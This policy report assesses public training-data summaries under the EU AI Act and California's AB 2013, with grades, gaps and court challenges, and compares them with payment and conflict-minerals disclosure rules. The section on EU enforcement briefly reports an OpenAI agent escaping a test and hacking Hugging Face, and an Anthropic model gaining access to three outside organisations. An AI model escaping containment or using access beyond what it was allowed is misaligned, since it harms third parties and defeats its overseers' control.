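The EU has no central list of public training-data summaries, so researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have been compiling one. They knew of five summaries in January 2026, 39 in early August and 80 by early December. The largest developers now publish summaries but leave out some of the most useful information that the template requires.

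### The search for the first summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) typed phrases such as "public summary of training content" into search engines and AI search tools, then looked through legal pages, technical reports and the pages where developers post their models. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them five months after the duty took effect.

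The researchers had more success with an index of open-source models, which helped them find summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash's Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. The fifth document was a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft had not labelled it as the legally required summary, but the researchers assessed it anyway because its structure was so similar to one.

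Some of the largest developers had published a few lines instead. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces in full the passages for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models. OpenAI states in a single sentence that the data came from the public internet, partners, and users, trainers and researchers. All three companies had signed the EU's code of practice, and Open Future points out that in it they acknowledged the duty to publish a summary.

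### How the researchers score a summary

The scoring system has 242 questions, each about one piece of information. Researchers score each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiply the score by a weight for the question's importance. For example, a developer that names its crawler but explains the crawler's purpose only vaguely gets 1 for the name and 0.5 for the purpose, before weighting.

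Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which reflects whether a rightsholder or regulator could act on the document. The researchers average the results within each of eight sections, then average the sections. Seven sections are based on the template, and one is based on the document as a whole. The researchers convert the two final scores into letter grades from A+ to F.

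A summary can get a high grade and still be false. "Correctness" is one of the six qualities, but the researchers had no access to the training data, so they could only judge what the developer had written.

The system also favours developers with simple data. Bria used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a separate comparison of 11 models, Maynard reports that the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 did not run their own crawlers. All three summaries scored 100% for transparency on scraped data, although none of the developers had to list domains. They answered the question properly, but it was much easier for them than for Google.

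Averaging can also hide serious omissions. Microsoft's Phi-4 card scored 87% for the transparency of the document as a whole but under 4% for the transparency of its public data sources. The card got a D overall, but averaging helps explain how a summary with no domain list can earn a C+.

One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, with no recorded disagreements. They had not yet tested the questions on rightsholders or developers. Mozilla, which had proposed a more demanding template with Open Future, funded the work and employs Gahntz. The grades are therefore best treated as informed opinions. The omissions they reflect are firmer evidence, because anyone can confirm them by reading the summaries.

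### Open developers and the largest companies

The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included grades for 64 of the 80 summaries by early December. The table shows a selection.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
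| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI has a grade above C+ for either quality. Most of the best grades went to European developers, but Mistral, which is French, got a C for both. Developers that release models for anyone to download, such as DeepSeek, don't necessarily get high grades either. The developers with the best grades mostly set out to use data they had licensed or could describe openly.

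In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. The argument is only partly convincing, because a developer that crawls millions of websites has far more to describe. But some of the missing details, such as the version of a public dataset, would take one line.

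### What the large developers leave out

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical summary from a large company. It is seven pages long, follows the template's order, and is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI gives some specific answers, naming its crawler, GPTBot, and three earlier models that generated synthetic data. It also says it may train on what people type into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, unless they opt out.

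The answers about web data are much weaker. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a non-profit's copy of the web, and gives no link or version. Common Crawl releases new collections throughout the year, each with different pages. The small publisher with 3,000 local history articles could search one, but it wouldn't know which OpenAI had used. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found the same gap in most developers' summaries.

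OpenAI was also supposed to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. It listed types of website instead, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" and "region-specific portals". As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that named the sites it crawled.

Developers can fairly complain about the ambiguities in the domain rule, which Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* within weeks of the template's release. But those ambiguities affect which names belong on the list and don't explain why there are no names at all.

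The template's question about licences has two boxes, yes and no. OpenAI added a third, "Other", ticked it, and explained that it has "broad partnerships" that may include access to material that isn't public. Even a publisher with a licensing deal can't disprove that answer.

Many summaries contain similarly evasive wording. The AI Accountability Lab cites Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a certain date and Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content. Readers can't tell from Microsoft's wording whether it used the method on the model in question. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, even in its answer about illegal content. Mistral had not named its crawler, and website owners need the name to block it.

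The summaries are also hard to find. The researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's on separate pages almost by accident, and OpenAI's through a general help page about the AI Act. Maynard had to extract Hugging Face's answers from the source code of an interactive web page. Despite the Commission's standard form, the documents are not standardized, so anyone comparing them has to do much of the work by hand.

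### Which models are missing a summary

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but did not appear to have one. Google made 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. The list also included models from smaller firms such as Bria, whose earlier summaries had received some of the best grades.

The 80 published summaries and 46 missing models cannot be added to get a total of 126 summaries owed, because some of the 80 are not yet required. Twenty are Microsoft's, and some of those cover early Phi models that came out long before August 2025 and do not need a summary until August 2027. One summary can also cover several models, as Apertus's does. The number of missing summaries is probably higher than 46, because the list of missing models includes none from China. In August, the lab complained that it could find only one Chinese developer's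 summary. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published summaries, but Alibaba and Moonshot, whose recent models the lab had mentioned, appear on neither list.

Developers' best defence for missing summaries is that older models have until 2027. This explains some of the absences, and Maynard thought it explained most of those he saw, including those of Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. But it couldn't excuse the lack of a summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, which he mentions, because that model came out in June 2026. Anthropic has since published one.

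Other cases depend on what counts as a new model. The lab's list of missing summaries includes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off. Its summary is more than a year late if Opus 4.1 is a new model, but Anthropic has until August 2027 if it is an update to Opus 4, which came out that May. Open Future had warned that developers could use version numbers to present new models as updates, though a small change in the number can also reflect a small change in the model.

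A related dispute is whether models in the same family need separate summaries. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that one summary might be enough if Luna is the base for Sol, but it intends to treat such models as separate in future assessments because they are so powerful. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that its disclosures about types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Google uses one document for broad families of models. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries, which the lab found often revealed important differences within a family.

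Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Open Future suspected that companies were waiting for a rival to publish first. It also suggested that they might not want to reveal how similar their data was, since each had probably collected as much of the public web as it could. If so, full domain lists would embarrass developers but reveal little to competitors.

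The prospect of fines seems to have persuaded OpenAI to publish, although the company has not yet filled in the whole form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, just before the AI Office could start imposing fines. Both are marked as the first version, and GPT-5.2 had been available since the previous December.

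### California's summaries

OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is much shorter. It covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words, some of them about helping people to "improve their daily lives". Comparing it with the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how much difference a form with fixed fields can make.

| Subject | California summary | EU summary |
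|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, with separate bands for images, audio and video |
| Public datasets | No names | Common Crawl |
| Crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot |
| User data | Information from users | ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, with three of the models that generated it |
| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled data |

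The last row is odd because OpenAI didn't exist in March 2013, so its own crawler can't have collected anything then. The earlier date might refer to pages that someone else saved, but OpenAI doesn't explain it. Comparing what a company tells two regulators is a poor substitute for having a treasury's records, but it can at least show outsiders where to ask questions.

According to Shen and colleagues, Google's statement is about as brief as OpenAI's and covers everything from its advertising to YouTube and Gemini. They consider Anthropic's the most detailed of the three, but Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identifies a single dataset. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, follows the law's numbered list just as vaguely, mentioning "publicly accessible,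 licensed, and proprietary datasets" under sources and owners.

Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, went through Anthropic's document item by item. His headline accusation, which rests mainly on AI-detection software, matters less than what he found missing:

- Anthropic put the size of its data at "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion back in 2024.
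- It referred readers to its model documentation for the dates of data collection, but the document for Claude Opus 4.7, its latest release when Johnston wrote, did not contain them.
- It gave no date for when it first used the datasets, which the law requires.
- It did not mention the printed books it had bought and scanned, or the pirated books that had come to light in a lawsuit.

Anthropic could reply that the term "high-level summary" lets it describe books as material from third parties. That argument is harder to make about the dates, because the law lists them as separate items. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers.

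Goodwin expects other developers to copy these early filings, since many had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would do. If the state does not object, a few vague paragraphs may become the accepted way to comply.

Sokhansanj found that California had not begun enforcing the law by January. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce it. The request may lead to closer checks, but the state would still have to decide how much detail it can demand. The law remains in force while xAI challenges it in court.

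### What the EU has enforced since August

The AI Office has much clearer powers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, access models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, concludes from those requests that the office expected companies to have their documentation ready. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk, had to answer additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may be its best chance of learning that a summary is incomplete.

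Most of the publicity has been about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, breaking into other organisations' computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after such break-ins. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

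Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, and did not mention training data. The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A fine in those cases would show that the office is willing to use its powers, but not that it will insist on a list of domains.

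The office is also investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites Euractiv. No fine or public order to correct a summary had followed by early December. Four months is a short time for an investigation, but the most obvious omissions would be easy to deal with. An official does not need to inspect any training data to see that OpenAI's answer about domains contains no domain names.

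### What a central register can fix

Payment reports had some of the same problems. British oil and mining companies first had to report for financial years beginning in 2015, and Canadian companies followed soon after. The two countries chose different ways to publish the reports.

Companies registered in the United Kingdom file their reports electronically with Companies House, the national company register, which publishes them in one place as data that anyone can download. Foreign companies listed in London file with the financial regulator instead, so a complete search requires checking both. Canadian companies post reports on their own websites, and the natural resources ministry keeps a page of links to those reports.

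The format of the reports mattered as much as their location. Many early Canadian reports were PDF files, which are often hard for computers to read. A campaigner who wanted to know what all Canadian companies had paid one government had to open each report and copy out the figures. Machine-readable files reduce much of that work to a simple search. The Natural Resource Governance Institute, a research and campaign group, built a public database, ResourceProjects.org, that gathered payments from reports in several countries.

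A register also makes some missing reports easier to spot, because anyone can see when a company files one year and not the next. A company that has never filed is harder to identify, because Companies House can't tell from the company's name whether it paid a foreign government for oil. GAO's counts of conflict minerals reports also leave out companies that should have filed and did not.

The EU can more easily find missing summaries for the most powerful models, because the AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission about these models. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central portal where developers would complete the summary through an online form. The small publisher could then search for its website once instead of opening 80 documents. The portal could also keep earlier versions, because a developer can otherwise replace a summary without leaving a public copy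 of the old one.

An online form could prevent some evasive answers too. If the field for domains accepted only domain names, OpenAI could not have filled it with "region-specific portals". A required field for the Common Crawl version would make developers name one. The form could not verify that the version was correct or that the list of domains was complete, so the AI Office would still need access to developers' records to check.

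## Court challenges and political reversals

Better disclosure forms help only while companies are required to complete them. In July 2010, Congress ordered oil and mining companies to report their payments to governments. A court then struck down one version of the rule and Congress repealed another, and most companies first reported in 2024. A court struck down only a few words of the conflict minerals rule, but the SEC then largely stopped enforcing it. California's training-data law now faces a similar challenge from xAI.

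### Three versions of the US payment rule

Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act gave the SEC 270 days to write a payment rule. The SEC missed the deadline by more than a year, and the charity Oxfam America sued it over the delay. The SEC adopted a rule in August 2012.

The American Petroleum Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups then sued to stop the rule, and in July 2013 Judge John Bates, of the federal district court in Washington, struck it down for two reasons. First, the SEC had assumed that the Act required it to publish each company's full report. Bates pointed out that the Act required only a public "compilation" of the information, as far as practicable. The SEC could still choose to publish everything, but it had to justify that choice. Second, the SEC had refused to exempt payments in countries that ban such disclosures, and Bates found its reasons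 inadequate. The oil industry had named Angola, Cameroon, China and Qatar as examples of such countries.

The business groups had also argued that the rule violated their right to free speech, but Bates did not decide that question. The SEC could therefore have kept most of the rule and explained it better. But it did not adopt a new version until June 2016, three years later and after a second Oxfam lawsuit.

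That version lasted less than eight months. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress repeal a recent regulation by a simple majority in each house, if the president agrees. Republicans had just won the presidency and kept control of both houses. President Trump signed the repeal on 14 February 2017, before any company had to file a report.

Congress did not repeal Section 1504 itself, so the SEC had to write a third version, which it adopted in December 2020.

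| | 2012 rule | 2016 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "project" | Left to companies | Based on contracts | Based on the resource, method and province |
| Countries that ban disclosure | No exemption | Companies could apply for one | Exempt, under certain conditions |
| Small listed companies | Covered | Covered | Mostly exempt |
| What happened | Struck down in 2013 | Repealed in 2017 | First reports mostly due in September 2024 |

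British companies had been filing reports for about eight years by then. The oil industry never persuaded a court that its payments had to stay secret. It won more than a decade of delay and a weaker rule, first on narrower points in court and then in Congress.

### Countries that left the EITI

The United States withdrew from the EITI in November 2017, nine months after the repeal. The government told the EITI that its standard did not fully account for American law. One difficulty was that US tax returns are confidential, so companies had to volunteer their income tax figures, and several of the largest refused. A payment rule could have compelled them to publish some of this information. The government said it would keep supporting the EITI in other countries.

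Azerbaijan had left in March of that year, a day after the EITI's board suspended it over restrictions on campaign groups. Equatorial Guinea had lost its place in 2010 after missing a deadline. The EITI's strongest penalty is to expel a country, which does little to deter a government willing to leave.

### What a government can make a company say

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. Courts still let governments require many statements, such as ingredient lists and health warnings. How closely a court examines a requirement depends on what the company must say.

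The lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The ad did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under this test, a government may require a "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial statement if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome.

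Other commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny, under a test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Noncommercial speech usually gets strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Under that test, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

A court might well apply the lenient test to a law that made the developer of Heron, the invented language model, publish the number of tokens in its training data. It would almost certainly be stricter if the law made the developer say that it had "exploited authors", because the developer could accept every fact about its data and still reject that description.

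### The conflict minerals case

The conflict minerals rule also faced a court challenge. If a company could not show that the metals in a product had not financed armed groups, it had to say, in its report and on its website, that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers and two other business groups challenged the whole rule in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, arguing, among other things, that the SEC had not properly weighed the rule's costs and benefits.

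They lost on those points, but in April 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the compulsory phrase violated the First Amendment. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that it made a company tell consumers that its products were "ethically tainted", even if they only indirectly financed armed groups. He suggested that the SEC could use the companies' information to publish its own list.

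The phrase was literally true of any product whose metals a company couldn't trace, but the court objected to the moral judgment it conveyed. A company that condemned the war in the Congo and denied any responsibility for it would still have to use the government's words.

A few months later, in a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, the full D.C. Circuit held that the lenient test also covered disclosure rules with aims other than preventing deception. The conflict minerals panel therefore reconsidered its decision, but in August 2015 it reached the same result by two votes to one. The majority now said that the lenient test covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale. It added that the SEC had no real evidence that the required phrase would reduce violence in the Congo.

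Companies still had to investigate their supply chains and report what they found. The business groups had succeeded only against the label.

### The SEC's retreat from enforcement

In April 2017 the SEC's staff gave up much more than the court had required. They announced they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that filed only the short form, without doing due diligence or filing the longer report. Michael Piwowar, the SEC's acting chairman, reasoned that the main purpose of due diligence had been to support the label the court had struck down. That is debatable, because a report on smelters and mines can be useful without the label.

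Most companies continued to do more than this policy required. Nearly all of those that filed in 2023 still carried out due diligence. This may be because their customers still sent them questionnaires, or because the rule remained law and new SEC leadership could enforce it. Companies can therefore keep complying with a weakly enforced disclosure rule once they have built systems to do so, but AI developers have had much less time to build such systems.

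### xAI's case against California

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company, now called SpaceXAI, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it until the case ended. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* sets out its three claims:

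1. **Trade secrets.** The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI argues that publishing its secrets would destroy their value.
2. **Free speech.** xAI argues that the law forces it to convey particular content and favours a viewpoint, so it should have to pass strict scrutiny.
3. **Vagueness.** xAI argues that the law doesn't make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail developers must give.

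Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court in central California, refused the injunction in early March 2026. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

The trade-secret claim has some support in earlier cases. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public, because it would have taken the manufacturers' trade secrets without compensation. Those companies could point to particular recipes, whereas *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports that xAI had not shown that AB 2013 would affect any trade secrets. *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Bernal complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

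The more detail California demands, the stronger this claim is. If a disclosure as short and vague as OpenAI's is enough, xAI would seem to lose few secrets, if any. xAI will have a much better argument if the state insists on the name of every supplier.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning on free speech. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use; someone with a medical question, for instance, might want to know whether a model's training data included medical information. xAI argued that California was trying to influence the views its models express by targeting "biased" data. Bernal replied that the language xAI quoted came from a union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law regulates what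 models say.

Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would meet the lenient *Zauderer* test. He applied intermediate scrutiny anyway, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under that stricter test, since evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers choose. Vague summaries don't threaten developers' trade secrets, but they may help xAI's case by providing little evidence that the law serves a purpose.

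The vagueness claim also failed. Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear on its own, but noted that the law follows it with a list of topics. He added that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. The law refers both to data used to "train" a system and to data used in its "development", and he left open whether the two differ. He also declined to rule on companies that license or adapt other developers' systems, because xAI had not shown that it was one.

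### The appeal and the conflict minerals precedent

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by early December.

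Several groups filed briefs supporting California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to any law that helps accurate information about products circulate. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, makes the most detailed comparison with other disclosure laws. It compares the summaries to ingredient lists and notes that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

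The brief cites the conflict minerals case only once, to support the claim that California has a legitimate interest in informing consumers and investors. The citation is slightly surprising because the government lost that case on free speech grounds. But the brief also answers the objection that defeated the SEC's label. It argues that under AB 2013, xAI writes its own disclosure "rather than the government supplying contested language" and can add any explanation it likes.

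This distinction is strong because AB 2013 requires developers to say whether a dataset includes copyrighted material, and a developer can answer yes and add that it considers its use lawful. It doesn't have to call its model "not found to be ethically trained". The D.C. Circuit's other reasons are more useful to xAI. If the lenient test covers only advertising and point-of-sale labels, it may not cover a document on a developer's website. The court also demanded evidence that a disclosure will achieve its purpose, which could be a problem for California. But the Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, and the brief cites several Ninth Circuit decisions that apply the lenient test more broadly.

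xAI relies more on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2024 about a law on social media. California had required platforms to explain whether and how they moderated categories such as hate speech, and the court held that this would make them reveal opinions on disputed political questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that the size and sources of a dataset are facts. xAI's best examples are the two items that ask about purpose: how the datasets further the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned them. A developer that removed racist text might have to explain a choice that some people consider political. But it could probably satisfy the law with a dull technical answer.

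xAI also draws on cases about notices that governments required in crisis pregnancy centres, which discourage abortion. Courts have treated some of those notices as too controversial for the lenient test. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that AB 2013 does not ask developers to report on bias or on measures against it. It also considers xAI's argument about the law's exemptions for security and defence systems weak.

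The court's reasoning could matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine AI disclosure laws across the country. A narrow ruling that one or two of California's requirements went too far would leave much more room for another law.

### The November 2026 climate ruling

On 9 November, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, a different panel of Ninth Circuit judges ruled on two California climate laws. SB 253 covers companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, about 1,971 of them by the court's estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). It requires three kinds of emissions figures:

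- **Scope 1** covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls.
- **Scope 2** covers emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys.
- **Scope 3** covers other emissions along its supply chain and from its customers' use of its products.

The court let California enforce the Scope 1 and 2 requirements. It treated them as commercial speech, because emissions can affect the risk to investors, and found that they probably pass intermediate scrutiny. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court as saying that no company has to "attribute culpability" or assign moral significance to its emissions. The SEC's label failed because it made companies do something very similar. The judges also relied on studies that found mandatory reporting cut these emissions by about 7% to 8%.

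The judges decided that Scope 3 reporting was not commercial speech, because it concerned the conduct of other companies, and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why. Companies would have to collect figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the requirement. The court also reasoned that California could have encouraged voluntary reporting or produced its own estimates, and that the state had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

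The court also found the other law, SB 261, probably unconstitutional. It would have made companies publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change, and the judges considered such reports to be predictions and value judgments rather than facts.

These were rulings on preliminary injunctions, so the companies and the state can still present more evidence. A lower court must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without Scope 3. If it can't, California could also lose Scope 1 and 2 reporting.

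### What the ruling could mean for supply chains

For AI, the ruling suggests that a state can most easily defend a disclosure requirement in court when it covers a developer's own actions. Heron's developer knows which sites it crawled, which datasets it bought and how it filtered the data. AB 2013 mostly requires this kind of information, so the ruling probably helps California more than it helps xAI.

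The position is less secure for facts that only suppliers know, such as the origins of a merged dataset or what a contractor paid the people who labelled it. If the broker had thrown away the web addresses, Heron's developer could only guess at the sources, much as a manufacturer guesses at its suppliers' emissions. A state that wanted this information might do better to require it from the broker, which would then be reporting on its own business.

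A state version of the conflict minerals rule could face the same objection, since most companies still could not trace their minerals in 2023. But the origin of the tin in a phone is a fact about the product itself, so disclosing it is more like the country-of-origin labeling that the D.C. Circuit upheld than like reporting the emissions of a customer's delivery van.

Training data also differs from emissions because California can't easily get the information elsewhere. The state could estimate a supplier's emissions from industry averages, but it couldn't use averages to work out which datasets went into Heron. That makes it harder to argue that the state has a less burdensome way to inform the public, although xAI could still propose voluntary disclosure.

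### Delay and dilution in the EU

European companies can also challenge disclosure rules in court by invoking freedom of expression, the freedom to run a business and trade secrecy. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a requirement to give the general public access to registers of companies' ultimate owners, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Anti-corruption campaigners had relied on those registers. A summary of training data reveals much less about individuals, so the court's reasoning is less of a threat to the AI Act.

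EU lawmakers are more likely to weaken disclosure rules before companies have to comply. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to look for human-rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. Before the duties took effect, lawmakers postponed them until 2029 and raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion.

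The training-data summary has so far avoided a similar cut. But the AI Act leaves the details to the template, so the Commission could shorten the list of domains without asking the European Parliament to change the law. It could use the same power to specify how developers should measure a domain's size, which would remove one of their excuses for leaving the list out.

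## Who used the disclosures, and for what

Campaign groups have made the most visible use of payment reports and EITI data, while few ordinary citizens seem to know that either exists. The groups have often obtained explanations from governments and companies, but they have much less often obtained money or changed a decision. Outsiders have learned far more about training data from openly published datasets and court documents than from the summaries that the law requires.

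### Campaigners, investors and officials

*Review of country-by-country reporting requirements for extractive and logging industries* (Porsch, Lechardoy and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Commission, drew on 83 payment reports and interviews with companies, officials and campaigners. Public awareness of the reports was low in most countries, but campaign groups were using them. Groups in producing countries mostly compared the companies' figures with their own governments' and asked officials to explain the differences. Groups in Europe mostly questioned the companies, a use the EU had not planned for.

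Campaigners particularly valued the reports for countries outside the EITI. They estimated that these countries received about 80% of the payments that UK-based or UK-listed companies reported for 2015. In Zimbabwe, which was not an EITI member, the local branch of Publish What You Pay held workshops that used Anglo American's figures for a platinum mine to teach 20 community representatives how to compare the mine's taxes with their local government's budget.

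Other groups help people use the figures. The Nigerian group BudgIT turns payment reports into infographics, and Global Witness published a handbook with ten ways to analyse them. One is to calculate what a community should receive from a nearby mine and follow the money into the local authority's bank account. File formats made this harder. For 2016–17, Canadian companies filed 687 reports as PDFs and only 27 as spreadsheets, according to Pedersen's chapter on extractives in *The State of Open Data* (2019).

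Companies may use some of this data more than campaigners do. The Revenue Development Foundation helps governments put mining licences and payments online. According to Pedersen, 65% of its 5,000 registered users came from mining companies and investors, and only 8% from civil society. A mining company might want to know who holds the licence for a piece of land.

Investors seem less interested in whether a country belongs to the EITI. Voconiq and Square Circle's *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022), written for the EITI's board, found few cases in which commitment to the EITI had influenced private lending or investment, except where aid donors also provided money. Some donors use the EITI as a condition for aid or loans.

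Tax officials have less use for payment reports, because the government should already know what it received. Pedersen cites a survey of officials in resource-rich African countries, which found that they most lacked shared data on project costs, reserves and production. Tax inspectors could use that data to work out what a company should have paid. Other agencies may already hold it, so better sharing within government might help inspectors more than another public report. Investigators can still find leads in published audits. Nigeria's anti-corruption chief credited the country's earlier EITI audits with the recovery of over 1 billion naira, according to *NEITI urges stakeholders to use oil, gas report for public debate* (2024).

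### From a published figure to a result

Open Ownership's *Lessons for an accountable transition* describes a case in Ghana where disclosure led to a government decision. In 2020 the country opened a register of the people who ultimately own or control companies. A local campaign group, Northern Patriots in Research and Advocacy, searched it for information about a company with a large gold-mining concession. After the group's investigation, the minister for mines told the licensing agency not to renew the company's licence, because Australian courts had convicted its directors of crimes.

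The campaigners had two advantages that readers of payment reports often lack. Ghanaian law bars people with criminal convictions from doing business in the country, so the information had a clear legal consequence. An official with the power to act on it was also willing to do so.

Payment reports have more often led to arguments about what the figures mean. In Niger, the French company Areva agreed in 2014 to new uranium contracts that people expected to increase its payments, but the payments fell. Campaigners who analysed its 2016 report noticed that royalties had dropped considerably although the company was extracting about as much uranium as before. A lower uranium price explained part of the fall, but Oxfam France and the local branch of Publish What You Pay suspected that Areva was also undervaluing uranium exports to France by up to €11,500 a tonne. Areva denied this and said the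 price reflected market conditions. The campaigners attracted attention from the press and the government, but Porsch and colleagues do not report any extra payment.

Two other comparisons ended in a similar way:

- **Uganda.** Campaigners found $14 million in reports by Tullow and Total that was missing from the central bank's annual reports. They asked officials to account for it.
- **Angola.** The government's figures differed from Total's by more than $100 million. The government blamed incompetence and accounting errors, which did not satisfy campaigners. Different ways of valuing payments made in oil could also explain the gap.

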